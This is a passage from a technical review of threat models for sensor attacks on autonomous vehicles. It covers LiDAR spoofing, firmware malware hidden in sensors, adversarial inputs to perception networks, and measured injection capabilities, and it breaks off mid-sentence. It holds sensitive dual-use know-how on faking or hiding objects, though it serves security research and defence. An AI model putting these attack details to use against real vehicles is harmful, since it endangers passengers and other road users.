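# Threat modelling for sensor-level attacks on autonomous vehicles: from spoofing capability to driving decisions

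## How an autonomous vehicle gets from sensor signals to a driving decision

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that does some or all of its own driving. Sensors measure the surroundings, and software uses the measurements to determine how to steer, accelerate and brake. Some of these vehicles need a person to watch the road and be ready to take over. Others, such as robotaxis from the American company Waymo, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In both cases, the software has access to the road only through the sensors.

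A sensor-level attack exploits that dependence by making a sensor report false measurements. The attacker usually does this by sending light, radio waves or sound from outside the vehicle, so they don't need access to its computers. A false measurement can lead to an accident only if the software takes it for a real object or position, the later stages fail to catch the error, and the vehicle brakes, swerves or carries on when it should not. A threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants and is able to do, has to cover all of these steps, starting with how the vehicle works when it is not under attack.

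### What the sensors measure

A LiDAR (short for light detection and ranging) fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. The distance follows from the delay:

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the delay, and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so each nanosecond of delay corresponds to about 15 cm of distance. A car 30 metres ahead returns its echo after 200 nanoseconds.

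The sensor repeats this in many directions and reports each scan as a point cloud, a set of 3D points, each with a brightness value. A single object can produce few points. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used a small rotating LiDAR with 16 lasers stacked two degrees apart. At 30 metres, the beams are about one metre apart vertically, so only one or two of them hit the back of an ordinary car. The horizontal spacing is much finer. At 0.2 degrees, a car 1.8 metres wide returns about 17 points per beam, or roughly 20 to 35 in total. Bigger sensors return many more, but the number always falls with distance.

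A camera records how much light of each colour reaches each pixel. That is enough to read a sign or recognise a brake light, but a single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it. Darkness, glare and bad weather make the inference worse.

Automotive radar sends out radio waves and analyses the echo. Most radars sweep their frequency, so the echo returns at a slightly different frequency from the one being sent at that moment, and the difference gives the distance. Movement also shifts the frequency (the Doppler effect), which gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Radar works in fog and rain, but *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) notes that radar has lower spatial resolution than cameras or LiDAR.

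Two other types of sensor measure the vehicle's own position and motion. A receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS, measures how long radio signals take to arrive from satellites, using stored data on their orbits and clocks. Each delay gives a distance, and four satellites are enough to solve for the receiver's position and the error of its own clock. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. The software adds up these measurements to track the vehicle's movement from its last known position without any outside signal, but the small errors also add up, so the estimate drifts until another measurement corrects it.

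Companies disagree about how many of these sensors a car needs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough for driverless service at scale, while Tesla's approach assumes that they are. In the sensor counts that Gupta and Passerone compiled for recent vehicles, Waymo's car has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, and Tesla's has eight to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR. A threat model therefore has to be specific to a particular vehicle, because false laser echoes have no effect on a car without LiDAR.

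### Why a forged echo passes for a real one

The receiver in a LiDAR is a photodiode, which turns incoming light into an electrical signal. It registers when light of the right wavelength arrives, and the sensor computes a point from that time and the direction of the beam. A plain pulse carries no information about its source. If light from another laser arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fires, the sensor records a point 15 metres away, just as if its own pulse had bounced off a bumper at that distance.

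Cao and colleagues explain that such an attack is hard to detect because it uses the same physical channel as the genuine measurement, requires no contact with the sensor, and does not alter the digital processing behind the sensor. Encrypting the data between the sensor and the car's computer would not help, since the false points come from the sensor itself.

Radars and satellite receivers have the same weakness in principle, because they accept signals from the open air. Forgery is somewhat harder to define for cameras. Gupta and Passerone describe attacks in which an electronic display shows a pedestrian or a speed limit. The camera records the display correctly, and the mistake arises only when software interprets the picture.

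In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point to countermeasures in newer LiDARs and consider it still difficult to fake an object within five metres against modern sensors and robust detection software. A forged point may also contradict the camera image or the previous LiDAR scan. The LiDAR cannot check for this itself, so software later in the pipeline has to do it.

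### One stopped car, from pulses to brakes

In the classical design, that software is a modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs that each pass their result to the next. Suppose a vehicle is travelling through a city at 50 km/h and another car is standing still in the same lane 30 metres ahead. Without braking, the vehicle would reach that car in a little over two seconds.

**Pre-processing** cleans the raw measurements and converts them to a common format. One example is Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, whose LiDAR processing Cao and colleagues described in detail. They studied the 2019 version, so it shows the principle and not the current state of the art. Apollo first converts the point cloud into a fixed coordinate system and uses a detailed map to remove points that lie off the road. It then sorts the remaining points into a 512-by-512 grid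 and computes eight values for each cell, including the greatest height, average brightness and point count. The thirty-odd points from the stopped car now occupy a few cells.

**Object detection** takes this grid, or a camera image, and outputs a list of objects. It relies mainly on a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers set these by training, in which an algorithm changes the parameters step by step until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. For each cell, Apollo's network computes the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, along with the obstacle's likely centre, height and type. Ordinary code then keeps the cells with a probability above 0.5, groups them into clusters, drops clusters with very low confidence and draws a box around each of the rest. Camera detectors produce similar output,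 which *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), a paper on attacking cameras and LiDAR together, describes as boxes with class labels and confidence scores.

A detector can report an object that is not there, such as a ghost car (a false positive), or fail to report one that is, such as a stopped car in the road (a false negative). Raising the detection thresholds reduces false positives but also misses more real objects that returned only a few points, so a defender cannot rely on higher thresholds alone.

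False positives and false negatives are errors in the detector's output, whereas injection and removal are attacks on the sensor. Injection makes a sensor report something that is not there, and removal makes it miss something that is. Injected points do not always cause a false positive, because the network may not classify them as an object.

Attackers can improve their odds by choosing false data to suit the network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Write *M* for the model, *x* for the original input, *y* for its correct label and *x′* for the altered input. An untargeted attack succeeds if *M*(*x′*) ≠ *y*, that is, if the output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong output *y′*. Cao and colleagues quote a standard way of writing the targeted problem:

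minimise ‖*x* − *x′*‖ subject to *M*(*x′*) = *y′* and *x′* ∈ *X*

The double bars measure the size of the change, and *X* is the set of valid inputs. In words, the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the desired mistake. This came out of work on digital inputs, where a program can alter any value directly. Somebody at the roadside has a harder limit than size, since only those changes count that their light or radio signals can produce in the sensor. (The next section writes this limit down as a set.)

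**Fusion** combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the vehicle's own position. For the stopped car, the LiDAR supplies the distance and the camera supplies evidence that the object is a car. The radar measures an approach at 50 km/h, which equals the vehicle's own speed, so the other car is standing still. Fusion can happen before or after detection. Early fusion merges raw data, mid-level fusion merges features that a network has extracted from each sensor's data, and late fusion merges the finished object lists. Gupta and Passerone argue that this choice matters for security. With early or mid-level fusion, a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the shared representation before anything has checked that sensor separately. Late fusion makes cross-checking easier but may lose some of the benefit of interpreting the data together.

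**Tracking** takes the object list from each frame, matches objects across frames and outputs a track for each one. A track follows an object over time and includes estimates of its speed, acceleration and turning rate. **Prediction** uses the tracks to forecast where each object will go over the next several seconds. For the stopped car, the obvious forecast is that it will stay where it is.

**Planning** takes the tracks, the forecasts, the route and the vehicle's own position and produces a trajectory, a sequence of points in space and time with a speed and heading for each. Here the choice is between stopping behind the car and changing lanes. To stop five metres short of the car, the vehicle must brake at about 3.9 m/s² over 25 metres, which is firm but not extreme. How long an error lasts can matter as much as whether it occurs. If a false negative hides the car for one more second,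 the same stop needs about 8.7 m/s², close to what tyres can deliver on dry asphalt.

**Control** receives the trajectory and converts it into commands for the throttle, the steering and the brakes.

Localisation runs alongside all this. It takes in satellite and inertial measurements, often compares camera or LiDAR data with a map, and outputs the vehicle's position and heading. Zhang and colleagues note that self-driving cars rely heavily on fusion for localisation because it must be accurate enough to tell one lane from the next. A traffic lane is typically about three and a half metres wide, so a position error of a few metres can make the planner treat the stopped car as if it were in the neighbouring lane. In a design like Apollo's, the same error would also shift the map-based filter, which could then discard points from the road the vehicle is actually on.

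### Vehicles that merge the modules

Some vehicles on the road in 2026 have only parts of this chain, or none of it. Tesla replaced the whole sequence from camera input to vehicle controls with a single neural network in a 2024 version of its driving software (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). The developers Wayve and Waabi are also taking this end-to-end approach, according to Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Other companies combine both approaches. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs a classical safety system in parallel.

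Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models but rejects a pure end-to-end design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This is the company's own account, and Axios remarks that the safety standards Waymo promotes also suit a company with a head start over its competitors.

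*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and observes that the systems it covers still have internal structure. In all of them, developers train the parts together towards the final driving behaviour.

This leaves a gap in the study of attacks. Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude end-to-end driving and assume the modular architecture. A single network may have no object list in which an analyst could look for the ghost car, but the analyst can still observe the sensor data going in and the driving coming out. Attacks on such models are discussed later, with the tests of complete driving systems.

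### Three questions about any attack

A claimed attack raises three questions. The first is what the attacker can inject or remove at the sensor. This is a matter of physics and measurement, and includes how many false points the attacker can inject, over what angle, at what distance and how reliably. The second is what error this causes in the software, such as a false positive, a false negative or a wrong position. The third is whether the vehicle then drives differently.

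Researchers have often stopped at component-level success, where one module, such as the object detector, gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. System-level success means that the attack changes how the complete driving system behaves, for example by making the vehicle brake, collide or leave its lane. Zhang and colleagues argue that component-level success does not guarantee system-level success. In their example, an attacker may inject enough points for the detector to report a ghost car ahead, but the victim may still not brake hard because the ghost car is too far away to require it.

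## Describing the attacker: goal, access, knowledge and possible false measurements

Someone who attacks a LiDAR may be standing at the roadside with a laser, or may have hidden code in the sensor before the car was sold. These two attackers can produce very different false measurements, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about the other. A threat model therefore has to specify the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and possible false measurements. The first three can be described in plain words, but the possible false measurements require some mathematics.

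### What the attacker wants

Most early LiDAR work was about ghost objects. Cao and colleagues set out to create one about five metres in front of the victim, because an obstacle that close is the most likely to force an immediate decision. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) and *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) kept this goal, with a distance of five to eight metres. According to *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023), a paper on defending object detectors, such an attack matters only if the detector reports the ghost car with enough confidence and the ghost is close enough to make the victim change its route.

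The opposite goal is to hide a real object. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that researchers regard hiding as more dangerous because it is more likely to end in a fatal collision. An attacker can try to hide an object by shifting or adding a few points so that the detector no longer recognises it. The sensor may still report everything that is there, along with a few false points, so this is an injection attack that ends in a false negative. With better equipment, an attacker can instead target a whole frustum, the wedge of space that widens from the sensor through the object's outline. According to the same paper, this has proved more powerful.

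An attacker can also leave an object visible but change its apparent distance. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, tested an attack that moves an object's LiDAR points forwards or backwards along the line of sight. The camera still shows the object in the same direction, so its image provides little evidence that the LiDAR data is wrong.

The attacker can also make the sensor report an outdated scene, as Hallyburton and colleagues did by replaying recorded LiDAR frames. At 50 km/h a vehicle covers almost 14 metres per second, so a one-second-old point cloud would place the stopped car from the earlier example about 14 metres too far away. The delay is hard to notice from a single frame because every point was correct when the sensor measured it.

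Other goals concern the vehicle itself, especially its position. In *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) sorted the attacks in 71 papers on cars, drones and warehouse vehicles by what they falsify: the vehicle's position, its velocity, nearby objects, lane markings or its mission. They then traced how false data could travel from each sensor to an action and counted 103 possible attacks, 26 of which earlier researchers had carried out. The count depends on how finely they divided the routes, but it suggests that the published goals reflect only what researchers have tried so far.

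Researchers disagree somewhat about whether blinding a sensor belongs on the list. Xu and colleagues leave it out because it blocks data crudely, gives the attacker little control and is easy to detect. That makes sense if the attacker wants to steer the vehicle somewhere, but less sense if they only want it to stop. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) forced a LiDAR into an error state, and the vehicle carrying it made an emergency stop even though the road was clear and the camera was working.

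### Where the attacker is

In what Xu and colleagues call the standard threat model, the attacker has no access to the vehicle, so they can't change its settings or install software on it. They can only alter its surroundings or interfere with its sensors from outside.

Cao and colleagues describe two places from which to do this. A device at the roadside can fire at passing vehicles, or the attacker can carry it in another vehicle in the same lane or the next one. A roadside device has the victim in reach only briefly. If it works over a 40-metre stretch of road, a car at 50 km/h gives it just under three seconds, or about 29 scans from a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. A second vehicle can keep up for longer, but then both ends are moving and the attacker has to stay on target. The easiest victim is a car waiting at a red light, which is why both Cao and colleagues and *Exorcising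 "Wraith"* include that case. Cao and colleagues had only fired at a LiDAR indoors, and they acknowledged that nobody could judge the aiming problem without road tests. (The next section covers the tests that followed.)

Xu and colleagues also recorded what an attack requires of the attacker. In their 2022 table, laser attacks on LiDAR need equipment that costs more than $1,000 and is bigger than a mug, work from more than five metres away, and go unnoticed by people in the vehicle. Prices change, but these details are useful to record because an attack that needs a large machine two metres from the car poses a different risk from one that works across a junction.

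Threat models usually exclude attackers with physical contact, who could put something on the sensor or tamper with its insides. *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the victim's sensor but can get hold of a similar one and take it apart. I think the exclusion is reasonable for a study of false signals, since somebody who can touch a sensor can also cover or break it.

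### What the attacker knows

*Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR perception, gives the usual definitions of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the perception system, including the structure of its neural network, its parameters and its training data. A black-box attacker knows none of this, and a grey-box attacker knows part of it.

These definitions only cover knowledge of the perception model, but LiDAR attackers also need to know about the sensor. A LiDAR fires its beams in a certain order at certain times, and this scan pattern determines which direction the sensor assigns to a false echo. In synchronised spoofing, the attacker times pulses to match the pattern and therefore needs to know it. Asynchronised spoofing doesn't require this knowledge, but the attacker loses most of the control over where the false points appear.

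Papers use "white-box" for both knowledge of the sensor and knowledge of the perception model. The survey *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) applies the label both to an attack that only makes a LiDAR report false points, with no perception model involved, and to one that selects false points to fool a neural network. A reader who takes the word in its usual sense would wrongly think that the first attack requires access to the car maker's software.

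In practice, an attacker can learn a scan pattern from a manual or by buying the same sensor, whereas the perception model of a commercial robotaxi is a trade secret. The roadside attacker in *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR attacks, therefore relies on publicly available scan patterns (white-box) but has no access to the perception model's parameters (black-box).

In their attack on Apollo, whose code is public, Cao and colleagues assumed white-box access to the perception model and argued that an attacker could get it by reverse engineering. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* dropped this assumption for its attack but kept it for its defence, which had to withstand an attacker who knows the model. This is sensible, because an attack is more worrying when it requires less, and assuming a more capable attacker makes a defence more convincing. *Temporal Consistency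 Checks* assumes an attacker who also knows how the defence works.

Hallyburton and colleagues also point out that some black-box attackers know a great deal about the scene. An attacker may not know how the detector works but still need to know exactly where the victim, the target object and the other cars will be. A study that takes these positions from a labelled dataset gives the attacker information that a real attacker would have to collect at the roadside in real time. So a threat model should state separately what the attacker knows about the scan pattern, the perception model and the scene.

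### An attacker inside the sensor

Hallyburton and colleagues study an attacker who has already placed malicious code in a LiDAR or camera, for example through a supplier or a software update. The code can read and change the data packets that the sensor sends to the vehicle's computer, but it cannot reach the perception model, the other sensors or the computer itself. The attacker knows the packets' format and timing and the sensor's datasheet figures, and assumes that the sensor is mounted level. The attacker does not know in advance the sensor's height or what else is on the car.

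The attacker's code gets its information about the scene only from the one sensor it controls. In the experiments, it ran a small object detector that found only 57 per cent of the real objects under noisy conditions and reported many that did not exist. The code still picked a real object 95 per cent of the time because it tracked candidates over several frames before choosing one. Limited knowledge of the scene therefore hinders this attacker less than the detector's errors suggest.

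The packet format limits what the code can do. Each packet has fixed places for the beam directions, so the code can change the distance along a beam, delete it, or fill in a distance where there was none, but it cannot move the beam. The vehicle can also check whether the data look normal. If |*P*| is the number of points in a scan, one such check is

*β* ≤ |*P*| ≤ *α*

where *α* is the most points the sensor can return and *β* is the fewest that a working sensor would plausibly return. Other checks concern the timing of the packets and the order of the echoes when the sensor reports two per beam. An attacker who stays within these limits passes all of them, so the checks narrow the choice of false data without preventing the attack.

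Even so, an attacker running code inside the sensor can control far more measurements than an external attacker can. A LiDAR with 16 beams and a horizontal spacing of 0.2 degrees measures 28,800 directions per scan, and code inside the sensor can write a distance for any of them. The roadside equipment that Cao and colleagues built could reliably control about 60, or 0.2 per cent.

Hallyburton and colleagues worked with simulators and recorded data, but in June 2026 Hallyburton and Pajic reported malware running on a real LiDAR. The malware stays dormant until an external light signal activates it, and the sensor then falsifies its own data. An external spoofer, by contrast, has to keep firing for as long as the false object is supposed to exist. An attacker using the malware doesn't need to aim precisely or know the route or the scene, but gets no confirmation that the signal has worked.

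The malware responded at distances of up to about 90 metres, and when the sensor was on a car passing at up to about 56 km/h. The sensor manufacturer's engineers gave technical support in a closed test environment, so the experiment did not exploit a flaw in the sensors on sale. The published trials are a selection, with no success rate given, and each effect on the complete vehicle was demonstrated only once. Outdoors, ambient light sometimes activated the malware by accident.

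For a threat model, external and firmware attackers differ mainly in when they do the difficult work. An external attacker has to get the timing and aim right for every victim, while a firmware attacker has to get into the supply or maintenance chain only once and may then have a whole production run to choose from. The later section on risk covers how likely each is to succeed.

### From recorded points to the set A

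The spoofing capability, written **A**, is the set of all false measurements that a given attacker can make a sensor report. Cao and colleagues introduced it for LiDAR and built it by firing laser pulses at a 16-beam LiDAR and recording the resulting false points as attack traces. About 100 points could appear at once, but only about 60 did so reliably, so they used traces of 60 points. They also used traces of 20 and 40 points to represent an attacker with slower or cruder equipment.

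The attacker can alter such a trace in three ways. Changing when the light arrives moves a false point nearer or farther along its beam. A larger change moves the point to another beam, and so to a different height, and can also move it sideways within a window of eight degrees. This window limits the pattern's width but not its direction, because the attacker can move the equipment to another spot around the car.

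To turn this into something a computer can search, Cao and colleagues wrote the changes as one matrix. Let *u* be a point's distance ahead of the LiDAR, *v* its distance to the side and *w* its height. The altered point (*u′*, *v′*, *w′*) is then

```
| u' |     | cos θ   -sin θ    0    τ |     | u |
| v' |  =  | sin θ    cos θ    0    0 |  ×  | v |
| w' |     |   0        0      s    0 |     | w |
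| 1  |     |   0        0      0    1 |     | 1 |
```

or, written out,

*u′* = *u* cos *θ* − *v* sin *θ* + *τ*

*v′* = *u* sin *θ* + *v* cos *θ*

*w′* = *s* × *w*

The angle *θ* rotates the pattern around the LiDAR, *τ* shifts it forwards or backwards, and *s* stretches or compresses its height. The brightness of each point stays the same. The extra 1 at the bottom allows the matrix multiplication to add a constant. For example, with *θ* = 0, *τ* = −5 and *s* = 1.5, a point ten metres ahead, 0.7 metres to the side and 0.4 metres high ends up five metres ahead, still 0.7 metres to the side, and 0.6 metres high.

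This example also shows a weakness in the model. Suppose the point lies at the edge of a pattern that extends 0.7 metres to either side. At ten metres, the pattern spans eight degrees. The matrix keeps the pattern's width in metres constant, so at five metres it spans 16 degrees, twice what the equipment achieved. The height factor is also too loosely constrained. It can take any value, but a real LiDAR only reports points along its beams. At five metres, beams two degrees apart are about 17 cm apart, and no false point can appear between them.

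In another respect the model is too strict, because one matrix moves all the points of a trace together and so leaves out patterns in which some points move and others stay. Cao and colleagues say they used only a subset of **A** and may have underestimated the attack.

Simple geometry shows how tight the eight-degree window is. At a distance *d*, an angle *φ* spans a width of

2 × *d* × tan(*φ* / 2)

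At five metres, the attacker's eight-degree window is about 0.7 metres wide, so it covers little more than a third of the back of a car 1.8 metres wide. The window is as wide as the car only at about 13 metres. Cao and colleagues suspect that this limited coverage is one reason why their recorded traces never produced a ghost object in Apollo when added unaltered to road data.

### What pre-processing does to the false points

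The neural network in Apollo works on the grid described earlier, so the false points have to get into that grid first. Let *P* be the genuine point cloud and Φ the pre-processing that turns a point cloud into a grid, so the genuine input is *x* = Φ(*P*). A false point cloud *T′* from the set **A** has its own grid, *t′* = Φ(*T′*).

It would be convenient if the network's input under attack were just *x* + *t′*. In work on digital images, researchers do add the disturbance to the input in this way. It fails here because several of the values in a cell are averages or maxima, and averages do not add up. Cao and colleagues therefore defined a merge operation, ⊕, with a separate rule for each kind of value. For the number of points *n* and the mean height *h*, the rules are

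*n*(merged) = *n*(genuine) + *n*(false)

*h*(merged) = [*h*(genuine) × *n*(genuine) + *h*(false) × *n*(false)] / *n*(merged)

Suppose a cell contains four genuine points from the road surface with a mean height of 0.1 metres, and the attacker adds six points with a mean height of 0.9 metres. The mean height of all ten points is (0.4 + 5.4) / 10 = 0.58 metres. Adding the two means would give 1.0 metre, which is higher than either group's mean and so cannot be the mean height of the combined points.

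Now suppose that the cell had 54 genuine points at the same mean height. The same six false points raise the mean to (5.4 + 5.4) / 60 = 0.18 metres. The attacker has done the same thing at the sensor, but the effect on the network's input is about a sixth as large. The effect of a false point depends on the genuine points already in the cell, which is another reason why knowledge of the scene matters.

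Pre-processing also discards information. Three points at heights of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 metres have the same count, mean and maximum as three points at 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0 metres. If their brightness also matches, the network receives the same input for both sets. This loss of information can help the attacker. In one successful attack with 20 false points, Apollo reported an obstacle made up of 283 points, because genuine reflections from the ground had fallen into the same cells and the software counted them as part of the object. However, Φ also includes the map-based filter, which removes false points off the road before they reach the network.

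With these pieces, Cao and colleagues could state the attacker's problem:

minimise *L*(*x* ⊕ *t′*; *M*) subject to *t′* ∈ {Φ(*T′*) | *T′* ∈ **A**} and *x* = Φ(*P*)

Here *M* is the perception model and *L* is a score that falls as the model becomes more confident that there is an obstacle at the chosen place. The condition on *t′* replaces the set of valid inputs in the earlier formula for adversarial examples. A later section explains how to search the values of *t′* that meet this condition.

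Cao and colleagues simplify by appending the false points and leaving all the genuine ones in place. If a LiDAR reports one point per direction, however, a false point replaces the genuine one, so a solid ghost object should leave a gap in the points behind it. The malware of Hallyburton and Pajic reproduced such shadows, which made the false objects more plausible. Appending also cannot represent the removal of an object, which requires **A** to describe which genuine points disappear as well as which false ones appear.

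### A description that fits any sensor

The set that Cao and colleagues built belongs to one LiDAR and one piece of equipment. Yan and colleagues wanted a notation that would work for microphones, motion sensors and radar as well. They treat a sensor as a chain of components, such as a photodiode, an amplifier and a converter that turns the signal into numbers. Each component receives a signal, adds some noise and passes the result on. For the whole chain they write

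*y* = *f*(*x*₁, *n*)

where *x*₁ is the physical signal that arrives at the sensor, *n* lists the noise at each component, and *y* is the measurement. (These letters are separate from those used for the grid above.) An attack adds deliberate noise *a′*:

*y* = *f*(*x*₁, *n* + *a′*)

The signal *a* that the attacker sends differs from the noise *a′* that ends up in the component. Light has to pass through a lens, for example, and radio waves may enter through a wire that acts as an accidental antenna. A further function for each component describes this conversion.

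The attacker chooses the signal according to

*a* = *g*(*ŷ*, *k*, *x̃*₁, *x̃*₀)

Here *ŷ* is the measurement the attacker wants the sensor to report, *k* is what the attacker knows about the sensor, and *x̃*₁ is the attacker's measurement of the signal reaching the sensor. *x̃*₀ is the attacker's measurement of the pulse the sensor sends out. It applies only to active sensors such as LiDAR and radar, and a synchronised spoofer uses it for timing. The formula has a separate term for knowledge of the sensor but none for the perception model.

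Yan and colleagues measure success by the difference between the measurement the attacker gets, *ỹ*, and the one they wanted:

*e* = |*ỹ* − *ŷ*|

If the attacker wants a false point at 5.0 metres and the LiDAR reports it at 5.3 metres, *e* is 0.3 metres, which corresponds to a timing error of two nanoseconds. This error hardly matters if the attacker's goal is only to make a ghost car appear, but it may spoil a carefully calculated pattern of points.

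In this notation, the set **A** contains every *y* that the sensor can report when *a* ranges over all the signals the attacker's equipment can send. There are infinitely many such signals, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, identify as a problem for describing threats in general. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the sensor's output and describing it with a few numbers, but this work has to be repeated for each sensor. An engineer can use the chain of components to see where a signal gets in and which part to change, but cannot use it to work out the number or width of false points until somebody has measured the components.

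Yan and colleagues exclude from their formalism attacks that change the thing being measured, such as pointing a hairdryer at a thermometer. The thermometer's reading is correct because the air around it really is hot. By the same logic, the formalism excludes an electronic display that shows a pedestrian to a camera, but a threat model for a whole vehicle still has to include this attack.

### When the set is too large or too small

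Assumptions about **A** have varied widely. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) tested between 10 and 200 false points, in patterns taken from recordings of partly hidden vehicles. Two of the defence papers set the limit at 200, and *ATLAS* cites earlier work in which attackers injected thousands of points per frame.

| Work | Knowledge of the perception model | False data the attacker can produce |
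|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Full | 20, 40 or 60 added points within 8° |
| *Temporal Consistency Checks* | Full, including the defence | Up to 200 added points |
| *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion* | None | 10 to 200 added points |
| *Exorcising "Wraith"* | Full | Up to 200 added points |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | None | A new distance, or none, for any beam, within limits on the total |
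| *ATLAS* | None | Thousands of added points per frame, or removed points |

If the set of possible false measurements is too small, a defence looks better than it is. A real car nearby can return as many as a thousand points, so suppose a manufacturer ignores any nearby "car" with fewer than 300. This would stop any attacker who can add at most 200 points, provided the software does not count ground reflections as part of the fake car, but it would not stop one who can add thousands. The published defences are more sophisticated and may well work against a stronger attacker, but tests with 200 points cannot show that. A set that contains only added points also cannot test whether a defence notices that a pedestrian is missing from the sensor data.

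If the set of possible false measurements is too large, researchers find attacks that nobody can carry out. For example, a program can easily spread false points across 20 degrees at a distance of five metres, and a detector may well report a car, but an attacker with 2019 equipment could not have produced those points. A common form of this mistake is to assume chosen-pattern injection, the ability to place false points in exactly the pattern chosen beforehand. Cao and colleagues found precise placement difficult even indoors. Guarding against impossible attacks with stricter detection thresholds would also make the vehicle miss more real objects.

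The right set also depends on the sensor. Cao and colleagues recorded their traces with a 16-beam LiDAR and added them to road data from a 64-beam model. They argued that the two have a similar design and that the attack should carry over. But they pointed out that the 64-beam sensor scans all its beams in about the same time as the 16-beam one, so an attacker could not hit more of them. A genuine car would return many more points on the 64-beam sensor, while the number of points the attacker could add would stay the same. They also suggested that LiDARs could fire in an unpredictable pattern, so attackers would not know when to send their pulses. Against such a sensor, the same attacker with the same equipment would have a much smaller **A**, and the figure of thousands of points per frame would have to be measured again.

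## What LiDAR spoofing has been measured to do

In 2017 researchers could place about ten false points in a LiDAR scan, and by early 2024 others had placed more than 6,000. Nearly all the figures in between come from one sensor, Velodyne's VLP-16, a 16-beam rotating LiDAR. Newer LiDARs have protections that the VLP-16 lacks. These protections remove most of an attacker's control over where false points appear, but an attacker can still erase real objects from the scans of several newer sensors.

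### From ten points to 6,000

Petit and colleagues carried out the earliest of these attacks in 2015. Their device caught the LiDAR's laser pulse and returned it after a delay, so the LiDAR overestimated the distance. The 2021 survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the LiDAR showed two ghost walls in different places. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues put the number of false points at 200 or more but consider the attack of little practical use. A delay can only add distance, so the ghost always appears directly behind the attacker's device, as seen from the LiDAR, and the device itself is the nearer obstacle.

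In 2017 Shin and colleagues got round this with synchronised spoofing of a VLP-16, sending false echoes before the genuine ones returned. They could make ghost points appear closer to the sensor than the spoofing equipment, but only about ten of them. They also shone a continuous beam at the sensor, which hid a 41 by 42 centimetre metal plate for less than four seconds.

In 2019 Cao and colleagues reliably spoofed 60 points on the VLP-16 indoors. Sato and colleagues give that number in their text but about 20 in an illustration. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* raised the number to about 200 on the same sensor in 2020, and later papers, including *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion*, usually assumed 200.

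None of these experiments came close to traffic conditions. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reports that Petit's team worked one metre from a stationary sensor, and that the experiments with ten and 200 points also used a stationary sensor, at up to five metres.

Two papers from 2023 raised the number of points an attacker could affect into the thousands. In one, physical removal attacks affected about 4,000 points on a VLP-16 indoors but fewer than 1,000 outdoors at 8 to 10 metres. The other, *PLA-LiDAR*, injected up to 4,200 points with a laser. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues report in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that it targeted three rotating models, the VLP-16, RS-16 and HDL-64E. The road trials used two cars driving at about 5 km/h, 5 to 15 metres apart, with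 some 20 kg of equipment in the attacker's car. The cars kept pace with each other and somebody aimed by hand, so the trials provide little evidence about hitting a car that drives past.

Sato and colleagues then injected 6,523 points into a VLP-16 at two metres indoors and 6,514 at ten metres outdoors in daylight. The indoor points covered 82.7 degrees. With 16 beams and a spacing of 0.2 degrees, the sensor takes about 6,600 measurements across that angle, so the attacker overwrote nearly all of them. The 2023 removal paper had attributed its weaker outdoor results to daylight, but Sato and colleagues suspect that its laser beam spread out too much before reaching the sensor.

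### Control over the pattern

Injecting a large number of false points is not enough to reproduce the shape of a car. Earlier papers on synchronised injection relied on chosen-pattern injection without demonstrating it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, for example, assumed that an attacker could set the distance, height and direction of each false point. Sato and colleagues tested this assumption by choosing patterns beforehand, including lettering, a car and a person, and comparing them with what a VLP-16 reported.

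The shapes were recognisable but had two kinds of error. Within a scan, individual points missed their chosen distance by about 10 cm (the inner-frame error). From one scan to the next, the whole pattern also jumped forwards or backwards by about 35 cm (the inter-frame error). These distances correspond to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds.

The paper puts both errors into a model of injection. If *x* is the chosen position of a point, measured from the LiDAR, the sensor reports it at

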